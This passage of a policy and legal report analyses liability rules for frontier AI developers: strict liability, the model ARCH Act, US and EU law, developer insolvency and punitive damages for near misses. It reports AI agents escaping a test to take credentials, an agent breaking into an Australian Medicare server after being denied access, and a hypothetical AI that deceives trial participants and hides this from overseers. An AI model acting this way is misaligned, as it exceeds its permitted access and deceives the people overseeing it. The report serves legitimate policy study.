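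The previous *Restatement* asked courts to weigh an activity's value to the community against its dangers, and some states still use that test. Frontier AI's high value would count against strict liability. Supporters of strict liability reply that blasting is valuable too, and that making a quarry pay for broken windows does not ban quarries. This reply is weaker for benefits the developer can't charge for.

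Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires a risk that persists even when everyone takes care. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is not taking care, so the rule may not cover this kind of misuse. American courts have generally refused to apply it to gun makers for a similar reason, since the danger comes mainly from what other people do with the gun. Kierans and colleagues look instead to nuclear power, where operators stay liable for harm that third parties cause if security was inadequate. That comparison supports making AI developers responsible for misuse, but a test of whether security was adequate resembles negligence more than strict liability.

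The doctrine therefore fits a model that escapes its developer's control better than one that a criminal uses. It also covers only physical harm, so it would not help a company that lost data or passwords. Courts can adopt the rule only one state at a time, when a case reaches them, so a developer choosing a release date now would have good reason to give little weight to the possibility that they will. A legislature could enact the rule before anyone is hurt.

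### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a template that any state legislature could adopt. It would settle the argument above by declaring that developing, training and releasing a frontier model are abnormally dangerous activities. The developer would be liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, and could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

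Harm counts as catastrophic if it reaches any one of four thresholds:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from a single event or accumulate over 12 months across one developer's models. Property damage also accumulates over 12 months. Infrastructure disruption has no numerical minimum, so it is probably the easiest threshold to reach. The US government treats health care as critical infrastructure, so an attack on a large hospital might qualify even if nobody died.

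The bill would apply only to developers that have done a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training. The number is in square brackets to mark it as a suggestion that each state can adjust. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that amount.

The bill applies its compute threshold to the developer and has a separate test for whether the model that did the harm is general-purpose and capable of a catastrophe. A small but dangerous model from OpenAI could therefore be covered, but a newcomer that reached the same abilities with a more efficient training method could fall outside the bill. This gap would widen as training methods improve.

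If several developers worked on the same model, the bill would make them jointly and severally liable, meaning that victims could collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose one frontier developer trains a model, another modifies it, and the result causes $5 billion of harm. If the second developer can pay only $1 billion, the victims can collect the other $4 billion from the first. The developers can then sue each other over their proper shares. Cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that only use a model would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. The bill would also void any contract that required one of these parties to reimburse a frontier developer, so the liability would stay with the company that chose the release date.

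The bill has a separate rule for open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computers, modify it or remove its safeguards. The developer can't then recall the model or repair every copy. The developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of the model within five years of release.

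Strict liability gives open-weight developers a particularly strong reason to test before release. If OpenAI finds a flaw in a model that it runs on its own servers, it can add a filter the same afternoon, but releasing an improved version of an open-weight model doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. But open-weight models also benefit many researchers and small companies that pay the developer nothing, so the developer can't raise its prices to cover the cost of liability. Strict liability may therefore stop some open releases whose total benefits exceed their risks.

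### Which hurried releases the bill would charge

The table applies the bill to some invented accidents and one resembling the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. In each case, a frontier developer rushed a model into use and someone suffered harm as a result.

| Result of the hurry | Would the developer pay under the ARCH Act? |
|---|---|
| Terrorists use the model to make a pathogen that kills 300 people | Yes, if the court accepts that the model caused the deaths |
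| An agent wrecks $600 million of factory equipment | No, unless other damage takes the 12-month total above $1 billion |
| A chatbot contributes to 120 suicides in a year | Yes, if the families can prove causation |
| An agent in an internal test steals another company's passwords | No |
| Criminals modify an open-weight model and shut down a power grid three years after release | Yes, if the attack was reasonably foreseeable |
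| The same attack happens six years after release | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the general rule has no time limit. A court could read the five-year period as the end of an open-weight developer's liability, or as an extra rule that leaves the general one in place.

Causation remains a problem throughout. Under the bill, victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, but they would still have to connect the harm to the model. Developers could not blame the model's autonomy, but they could still blame a terrorist who used it. The institute clearly wants the bill to cover misuse, since its summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm. A court might still decide that the terrorist's crime, not the model, was the proximate cause.

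Because of its thresholds, the bill would not make developers pay for a large part of the risk that racing creates. If releasing a model two months early raises the chance of the $600 million factory accident from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, expected harm rises by $180 million, but the bill adds nothing to the developer's expected costs if that is the only accident of the year. If the same early release raises the chance of a $20 billion accident from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, the bill adds as much as $800 million. Developers would therefore have good reason to concentrate their testing on the larger accident. That is sensible if ordinary law makes them pay for the smaller one, but the obstacles described above suggest that it often won't.

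The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest example of the gap. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models or software. The harm was far below $1 billion, but the agents had escaped from a test, and a similar escape could have done much more harm. Weil's proposal for punitive damages in such cases, covered in a later section, is one attempt to make near misses expensive for developers.

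For smaller harms, the Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended that courts presume negligence by developers of a middle tier of advanced models unless the developers could show otherwise. The ARCH Act has no such tier, but the institute's companion template, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. This would settle the question left open in cases like *Garcia*, but victims would still have to show that the model was defective.

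### American law in December 2026

No federal statute makes frontier developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause. The Trump administration favours liability in principle but wants to rely on existing law. According to Stanciuc, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, this principle is close to strict liability and goes further than existing law, which mostly requires proof of carelessness or a defect.

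It is also unclear how existing law would apply. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on how careful developers must be, or on how to divide the blame between a developer and a business using its model. On October 9, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", but did not specify what would happen to those that refused.

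AI executives had also signed safety commitments at the White House on September 29, which Trump called "morally binding". A moral commitment gives an injured third party no new right to sue. But the commitments list controls and audits that companies should adopt, so a plaintiff might use them as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Kierans and colleagues suggest that other voluntary standards could be used this way.

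The next day, Senator Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents that hack other organisations' systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his plan to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking. Several other Republicans were more worried about falling behind China. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that existing tort law was flexible enough for new situations, but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

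Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced their bill by October 1. Stanciuc describes it as covering developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Liability under the bill depends on fault, whether the final test is recklessness or reasonableness. The bill could punish a developer that released a skilled hacking model without safeguards, but a developer that added the customary safeguards and released too early would probably owe nothing.

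Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further on October 7 with a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Under the draft, developers would owe damages for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. The economic case for liability is strongest for third parties. The draft concerns harm done by AI agents, so it fits the Hugging Face intrusion more closely than the ARCH Act does. A discussion draft is circulated for comment and has no legal force.

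The AI LEAD Act is older and more detailed. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it was still gaining cosponsors in March 2026, as PolicyRisk records. Bexis (2025) lists four grounds for suing under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express promise, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. To address the problem of hidden evidence, the bill would also let a court infer a design defect from the accident itself, if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a design defect and this one had no other sole cause, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

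That inference would help the hospital patient's family, who could not say which part of the model's training went wrong. It would be weaker for a new kind of accident, because nobody would know what ordinarily causes it. The bill would still require a defect, so it would not make a developer liable for every harm that its model causes.

Bexis criticises the bill for building on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Supporters of a charge on racing want some slowdown, so the dispute is partly about how often the delayed products would have been dangerous.

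A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, S 358, came close to the strict liability rule that Weil favours. It would have made developers liable to non-users when a model did something that would be a tort if a human did it. The bill did not pass that year.

California's SB 1047 relied on safety duties instead of strict liability. It would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of very large models for harm that resulted from a breach of those duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, written while the bill was pending, called its rules reasonable but argued that developers should also be strictly liable for harm from unpredictable and uncontrollable systems.

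Illinois legislators have considered limiting liability instead. SB 3444, described in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), would protect developers from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a company must not have acted intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety and transparency reports. The ARCH Act has nearly the same damage thresholds but the opposite effect. Under SB 3444, a developer that carelessly rushed a release would pay for an accident that killed 50 people but might pay nothing for one that killed 500. In the release-date formula, its share of the largest harms would fall close to zero. The bill would encourage developers to publish reports but remove much of their financial incentive to act on them.

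Congress could also block state liability laws through preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. This matters because most American tort law comes from the states. Four federal proposals treat the question differently:

- **The Great American AI Act.** Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte released this discussion draft in June 2026. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ARCH Act singles out frontier development, so it would probably fall under the ban. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone and has a better chance of surviving. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.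 In July, its sponsors introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports.
- **The Senate negotiators' draft.** In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a text that would create a federal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A power to block releases could stop some hurried ones directly. A duty of care would leave the careful but early release uncharged.
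- **The Trump America AI Act.** This draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, also includes a duty of care. It would override some state rules but allow stronger state protections, and it may leave general consumer-protection law in place, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.
- **The AI LEAD Act.** It would displace only state laws that conflict with it, and states could add stronger protections, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

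Weil (2026) was still calling for new legislation at the end of October. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* proposed three legal changes that would hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

### The European Union's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made claims easier to prove, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty had caused the harm. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

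The EU's revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and is due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, a point still in doubt for American plaintiffs. A developer can be liable for a defective model even if it took reasonable care, and also when another company has built the model into its own product. The developer can't use a contract to escape an injured person's claim, and its liability to that person does not shrink because a third party helped cause the damage.

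Victims still have to show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. But courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer would gain less from keeping its testing secret than it would in most American courts.

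The directive has a gap that matters for racing. By default, a company escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer can't use the defence just because it cut its own tests short and missed the defect, since the defence depends on what anyone could have known. But it may still succeed for a dangerous ability that no existing test could find, which is the kind of risk that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is meant to cover.

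The directive also compensates only individuals. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of personal data files, and damage to property that is not used solely for work. The family of a patient who died in a European hospital could bring a claim, but the hospital could not use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its network, and neither could a company in Hugging Face's position. The hospital and the company would have to rely on national law, which often requires proof of fault.

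## When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

If an accident does $100 billion of damage and the developer has $20 billion in assets, victims can collect at most $20 billion from it, however strict the liability rule. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. Managers can anticipate this limit before they release a model, so it also affects how long they test.

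### How a limit on assets weakens care

Shavell set out the standard version of the argument in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Applied to a release, it runs:

1. A strictly liable developer owes the full harm, H, but can pay no more than its assets, A.
2. In deciding how long to test, it compares the cost of delay with the fall in its expected payment. That payment is the probability of an accident times H or A, whichever is smaller.
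3. While H is below A, a larger possible harm makes more testing worthwhile.
4. Once H exceeds A, any further harm falls on the victims. The developer's expected payment stops rising, and so does the time it spends on testing.

In the release-date formula, the collectable share s becomes A/H, so s·H equals A and the developer's choice of release date no longer depends on the size of the accident. A developer with $20 billion would test for the same length of time whether it risked a $100 billion accident or a $1 trillion one. If a month's delay costs society $80 million, as in the earlier example, the best delay for society is 3.7 months for the $100 billion accident and 8.3 months for the $1 trillion accident.

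The table applies the formula to developers of different sizes, each facing a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion accident. As before, a month's delay costs the developer $200 million if its rival releases at once and $80 million if the rival waits too.

| Developer's assets | Collectable share (s) | Delay if the rival releases at once | Delay if the rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.05 | none | none |
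| $20 billion | 0.2 | none | 0.4 months |
| $50 billion | 0.5 | 0.4 months | 2.3 months |
| $100 billion or more | 1 | 1.8 months | 3.7 months |

For the developer with $20 billion, testing initially reduces the expected bill by $100 million a month. That saving justifies waiting about two weeks if the rival also waits, but not waiting at all if the rival releases at once. Two such developers could therefore both release immediately or both wait two weeks, and in either case neither would gain by changing its choice alone.

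The two developers are more likely to release immediately. Waiting together saves each of them only about $4 million compared with releasing together, while a developer that waits two weeks alone loses about $49 million. A developer would delay, even briefly, only if it thought the chance of its rival waiting was above five in six. The same problem arises for any developer with between $16 billion and $40 billion. A richer developer waits at least briefly whatever its rival does, while a poorer one never waits. Partial liability can therefore leave developers needing the kind of assurances from each other that antitrust law makes risky.

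Negligence can work better than strict liability here, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose a court would require 1.8 months of testing, which costs the developer $367 million if its rival releases at once. Skipping the tests exposes the developer to a 1 per cent chance of losing everything it owns. A developer with more than $37 billion would do all the testing, whereas under strict liability a developer with $38 billion would release at once. But this advantage depends on courts finding careless developers liable. If victims had only a 50 per cent chance of proving carelessness, the developer would do the testing only if it had at least $73 billion to lose.

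### Companies with little to lose

A liability rule can also put a well-funded leader at a disadvantage. Suppose the leader has $100 billion and finishes its model on March 1. Expecting a rival to release as soon as it can, the leader tests for 1.8 months, until about April 25. The rival has $5 billion, finishes an equally capable model on April 1 and releases it the same day. Its expected bill for releasing untested is $50 million, while the leader's would have been $1 billion. The rival therefore reaches customers more than three weeks before the leader, with a model two and a half times as likely to cause the accident.

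Liability still lowers the total risk in this example, because without it both companies would have released untested models. But it shifts customers to the less careful company and gives investors a reason to back companies with few assets to seize.

Large companies can also move their risky work into small ones. As evidence that judgment-proofness affects behaviour, Trout cites Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*. They studied American industries in which workers risked diseases that appear years after exposure, such as cancer. Small firms had multiplied in these industries, and Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that attempts to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the country by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. Other changes in those industries may explain some of the growth. Also, because the diseases appear slowly,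 a firm can close long before anyone sues, while an AI accident might produce claims within days.

A frontier developer would find the manoeuvre harder, because training a top model takes billions of dollars of computing power, which a shell company with no assets could not pay for. The developer could still train the model itself and release it through a thinly funded subsidiary. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay for its subsidiary's wrongs, but usually only if the parent has abused the separation between them. A law that places liability on whoever trained the model, as the ARCH Act does, would make this tactic less useful.

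### Other things the owners could lose

Shavell's argument is based only on the assets that a court can seize. Trout reviews several reasons why a company might take more or less care than it would if only those assets mattered.

The economist T. Randolph Beard noticed that the prospect of insolvency makes precautions cheaper for a company's owners. If a developer spends $200 million on testing and an accident then bankrupts it, that money would otherwise have gone to the victims, not the owners. With a 50 per cent chance of such an accident, the testing has an expected cost to the owners of only $100 million. With a 1 per cent chance, the expected cost is $198 million, so the effect hardly matters for rare disasters. The effect also applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, not to those that make it less severe.

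Future profits matter much more for frontier developers. In *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017), Evans and Gilpatric pointed out that the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. Suppose our developer has $20 billion of assets but investors value it at $100 billion because they expect it to grow. An accident that bankrupts it costs the owners $100 billion, so they have the same reason to wait 1.8 months as a company that could pay in full. The victims may still receive little more than $20 billion. They could take over the business as creditors and sell it, but an AI company that has just caused a disaster might not sell for much. Trout notes that the main assets of AI startups are often algorithms and skilled staff, and in California, where many of them work, employers can't use non-compete clauses to stop staff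 joining a rival.

The same fear of bankruptcy can encourage haste. Evans and Gilpatric distinguish bankruptcy caused by an accident from bankruptcy caused by poor profits. When an accident is the main threat to a company, its owners may take more care than is best for society. When the main threat is running out of money, they may take less care than Shavell's argument predicts, because every precaution uses up cash. Trout thinks many AI startups face the second threat, since a startup that grows too slowly can lose its investors long before any disaster happens. He cites studies, including one on airlines, that link financial distress to less safe products and more workplace injuries, though financial distress may affect safety in other ways too.

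A government rescue would reduce what the owners stand to lose. Trout calls this charity hazard, and says it requires a disaster large enough to force the government to act and an industry too important to let fail. If the owners of the $100 billion company see a 50 per cent chance that the government would save their shares, their expected loss from ruin falls to $50 billion, and the delay shrinks from 1.8 months to about two weeks. If the government instead kept the company's models running but let the shareholders lose everything, the owners would have as much reason for care as before.

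Neither past disasters nor current politics suggests that developers can count on help. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found little charity toward the companies responsible, although they relied on the government's emergency response. An AI disaster might lead to a crackdown instead of a rescue, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which gives the company particular reason to doubt it would get help. However, administrations of both parties have come to treat frontier AI as important to national security, which makes some kind of rescue more plausible.

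### Can today's developers pay?

Trout tested whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt the leading AI companies. He chose that figure because he believed it was about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would easily have survived, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups such as Mistral and Imbue would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money.

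Anthropic would now pass. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its stock market listing. In November 2026, it announced that it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which would raise about $79 billion before fees and bring the total to roughly $200 billion. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened 34 per cent higher the next day.

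For comparison, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, with final approval in July 2026 (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). That is about eight days of the company's revenue, which was about $17 billion in the third quarter, according to CNBC figures in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*. A $20 billion liability would be 13 times as large as the settlement, and the $100 billion accident 67 times.

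OpenAI is a harder case. It reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), and its revenue was nearing $70 billion in October (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). But it expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, and its latest reported quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, against $567 million for Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). A $20 billion liability would therefore equal about five months of OpenAI's expected 2026 cash burn.

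OpenAI could probably survive that liability if investors stayed calm, but they may not. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) describes difficulty raising money and a fundraising target cut to $20 billion, so the liability would double the amount the company needs to raise.

Trout treated xAI as a startup with an unusually rich backer. xAI is now a division of SpaceX (PitchBook, 2026), and SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The group could pay $20 billion, but victims might be able to collect from only part of its money if a separate subsidiary releases the models.

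These balances overstate what victims could collect, because the developers have promised much of the money to others. Anthropic has $630 billion in contracts for computing power, and Tully reports that it cannot cancel about 70 per cent of that, or $441 billion. OpenAI has $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030, according to Radar Digital. If a company fails, victims usually have to share what is left with suppliers whose contracts are unpaid.

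Suppose Anthropic caused a $100 billion accident and lost so many customers that it went bankrupt. If its computing suppliers claimed the full $441 billion and shared its $200 billion in cash with the victims in proportion to their claims, the victims would receive about $37 billion. They could receive more, since the suppliers could resell much of the computing power and would then have smaller claims. Even so, a company with twice the cash needed to pay for an accident might leave most of the harm uncompensated.

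The same contracts increase the cost of waiting, because a developer that owes fixed sums for computing power needs steady revenue to pay them. A delayed release can therefore threaten its survival as well as its profits. In its filing for the stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it might delay a model for further testing, which could hurt its competitive position, and that a severe incident could expose it to liability, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The release-date formula compares these two costs. Insurance may not cover the liability, since Anthropic also said that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident.

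### Is insolvency the main problem?

Scholars who support developer liability disagree about how much insolvency matters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, lists it first among three causes of underinvestment in safety, ahead of the race between companies and slow regulators. He argues that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. For scale, he cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the Covid pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Weil also treats insolvency as a central problem.

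So did Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, who argued that liability alone would not make developers careful enough because they could not pay for the worst accidents. By December 2025 he had changed his mind. Trout wrote that the result of his $20 billion test "came as a surprise", and concluded that other problems mattered at least as much as insolvency:

- **The race for market share.** Work on rare disasters wins few customers, so companies in a hurry neglect it.
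- **Research that rivals can copy.** A company bears the full cost of a new safety technique but shares the benefit with its competitors.
- **A shared reputation.** One company's disaster could turn the public against all of them, yet each company counts only its own loss.
- **Overconfidence.** Founders of young companies may underestimate the danger.

The release-date formula supports his point about overconfidence. A developer that can pay in full, but puts the chance of the $100 billion accident at 0.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, releases immediately if its rival does. The earlier Trout paper similarly argues that the developers that get furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, an example of what economists call the winner's curse.

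Trout also asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks not, and infers that something other than insolvency drives their decisions. This is weak evidence for ranking insolvency low. A chief executive who would ignore an $80 billion requirement might ignore any liability, which would be an argument against liability in general. Or he might ignore it because the harm he could cause is far larger than $80 billion, which is Friedman's point.

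Much of the disagreement between Trout and Friedman comes from the different sizes of accident they consider. Trout set his test at $20 billion because he wanted to know what insurers could add, while Friedman's smallest example is more than six times as large. The rise in valuations since 2025 strengthens Trout's argument about accidents costing tens of billions of dollars, which Anthropic can now pay for and OpenAI might survive, but it makes little difference for an accident on the scale of Covid. Trout also accepts that insolvency remains a serious problem for smaller companies.

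### Payable, ruinous and final harms

A payable harm is one that the developer can compensate in full and stay in business. The limit depends on the company. A $20 billion accident would be payable for Google but would probably bankrupt Mistral. Insolvency does not weaken liability for payable harms. The obstacles are mainly those that the hospital patient's family faced, such as proving carelessness and causation. If the law removed them, s would be close to 1 and a large developer would have a strong financial reason to test for such accidents.

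A ruinous harm exceeds what the developer can pay, but leaves courts and claimants in place. An accident as costly as Covid would cost about 80 times Anthropic's cash and more than ten times its value at the November listing. The company might still take a lot of care to avoid such an accident, because its owners would lose $1.5 trillion. But they have no financial reason to make the accident smaller if the company would go bankrupt anyway. For example, they would gain nothing from a safeguard that cut the deaths from an engineered disease from ten million to one million if either toll would bankrupt the company. Later sections examine proposals meant to restore that reason by charging developers before such an accident or making their rivals cover the shortfall.

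If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to award damages, so s is zero however rich the developer is. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 per cent. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The developer's managers would die too, but in Tan's model fear of death does not stop a developer that expects its rival to release anyway.

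Liability might still reduce this danger indirectly. Trout argues that if smaller catastrophes and extinction have related causes, efforts to prevent the smaller ones should help prevent extinction too. This is plausible for a model that hides its aims or copies itself to outside computers, because a test that catches this behaviour could prevent an accident the developer can pay for today and something much worse from a more capable model later. It is less plausible that safeguards against ordinary fraud or faulty medical advice would help prevent extinction. A developer that tests mainly for accidents it could be sued over will therefore reduce the risk of extinction only where the same tests address both.

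## Charging for harms that no court could collect

When a disaster would cost more than the developer owns, the law has to charge the developer before the disaster or charge somebody else. Weil would make the developer pay extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse. Friedman would make the developer's rivals pay whatever the developer cannot. Trout would have the government collect a fee for the risk before the developer trains the model.

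### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is $2 billion of expected harm, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests diverting part of such awards to an AI safety fund, because their purpose is to deter developers and they do that whoever receives the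 money.

An award of $2 billion is the right size only if an accident like this was bound to happen. If the chance was 1 in 100, the developer would have expected to pay just $20 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award therefore has to be larger when near misses are rarer:

award = E/q

A near miss is an accident that causes limited, payable harm but shows that a much larger disaster was possible. If E is the expected harm from disasters too large to pay for, and q is the chance that the same conduct leads to a near miss, then a developer charged E/q after a near miss expects to pay E.

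Weil's own formula also divides the money among several victims. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he sets each plaintiff's punitive damages at

N · (CP/CT) · (EP/EA)

N is the same quantity as E. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is all the payable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. If the only possible near miss has probability q, CP/CT equals 1/q and the formula gives E/q. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average of EP across all the injuries.

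Weil suggests that a court could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. That would be easier, but it would remove the adjustment for rare near misses. The clinical trial award would be $2 billion no matter how unlikely the accident had been, and developers would pay too little on average.

The table shows the award for a release that could cause a $10 trillion disaster.

| Chance of the disaster | Expected harm (E) | Award if q = 1% | Award if q = 10% |
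|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 5,000 | $2 billion | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $1 trillion | $100 billion |

With q at 1 per cent, a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster leads to a $10 billion award, and a 1-in-1,000 chance leads to a $1 trillion award. Anthropic has roughly $200 billion in cash, enough to pay only the smaller award. Even a company worth $1.5 trillion would struggle to raise the larger sum by selling new shares, because few investors would buy them after such a verdict. The method therefore works best when the risk of disaster is small and near misses are common. It works less well for the most dangerous releases, because the developer could go bankrupt before paying the full award.

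The charge can still delay those releases. In the base case of the release-date formula, a month of testing removes 39 per cent of the remaining risk and costs the developer $200 million. If testing reduces near misses and disasters in the same proportion, an expected charge of $10 billion delays the release by 6.4 months. If the developer can pay only $200 billion of the $1 trillion award, the delay falls to 3.2 months. In the 1-in-100,000 case, the charge is affordable but too small to delay the release by itself, because the first month of testing would save the developer less than $50 million.

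### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the incident through documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access.

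*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this took “way too long” (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

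Suppose Services Australia sued OpenAI in an American court that had adopted Weil's rule, and proved that investigating and repairing the damage had cost $500,000. (All figures in this example are invented.) The jury would then have to estimate three more things.

The jury would need an estimate of the expected harm from disasters that OpenAI risked by running this agent without safeguards. Weil proposes that specialists list ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down a power grid. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of causing it, and the chance that it would do so if capable. The sum is a minimum, because the list will be incomplete. The breach can help the specialists decide what to list, but it should not raise their probabilities, since the jury is judging what OpenAI knew or should have known beforehand.

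The jury would also need to estimate the chance of a near miss, which is tiny for one run of an agent and close to 100% for billions of runs. It could consider a single run or all of them, as long as it calculated the expected harm on the same basis. If it divided the expected harm from OpenAI's whole research programme by the chance of a near miss in a single run, the award would be far too large.

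Finally, the jury would have to decide how closely the breach was linked to the larger danger. Blocking the agent from Australian government websites would have prevented this breach but done little to prevent worse ones, while training it to stop when denied access might have prevented both.

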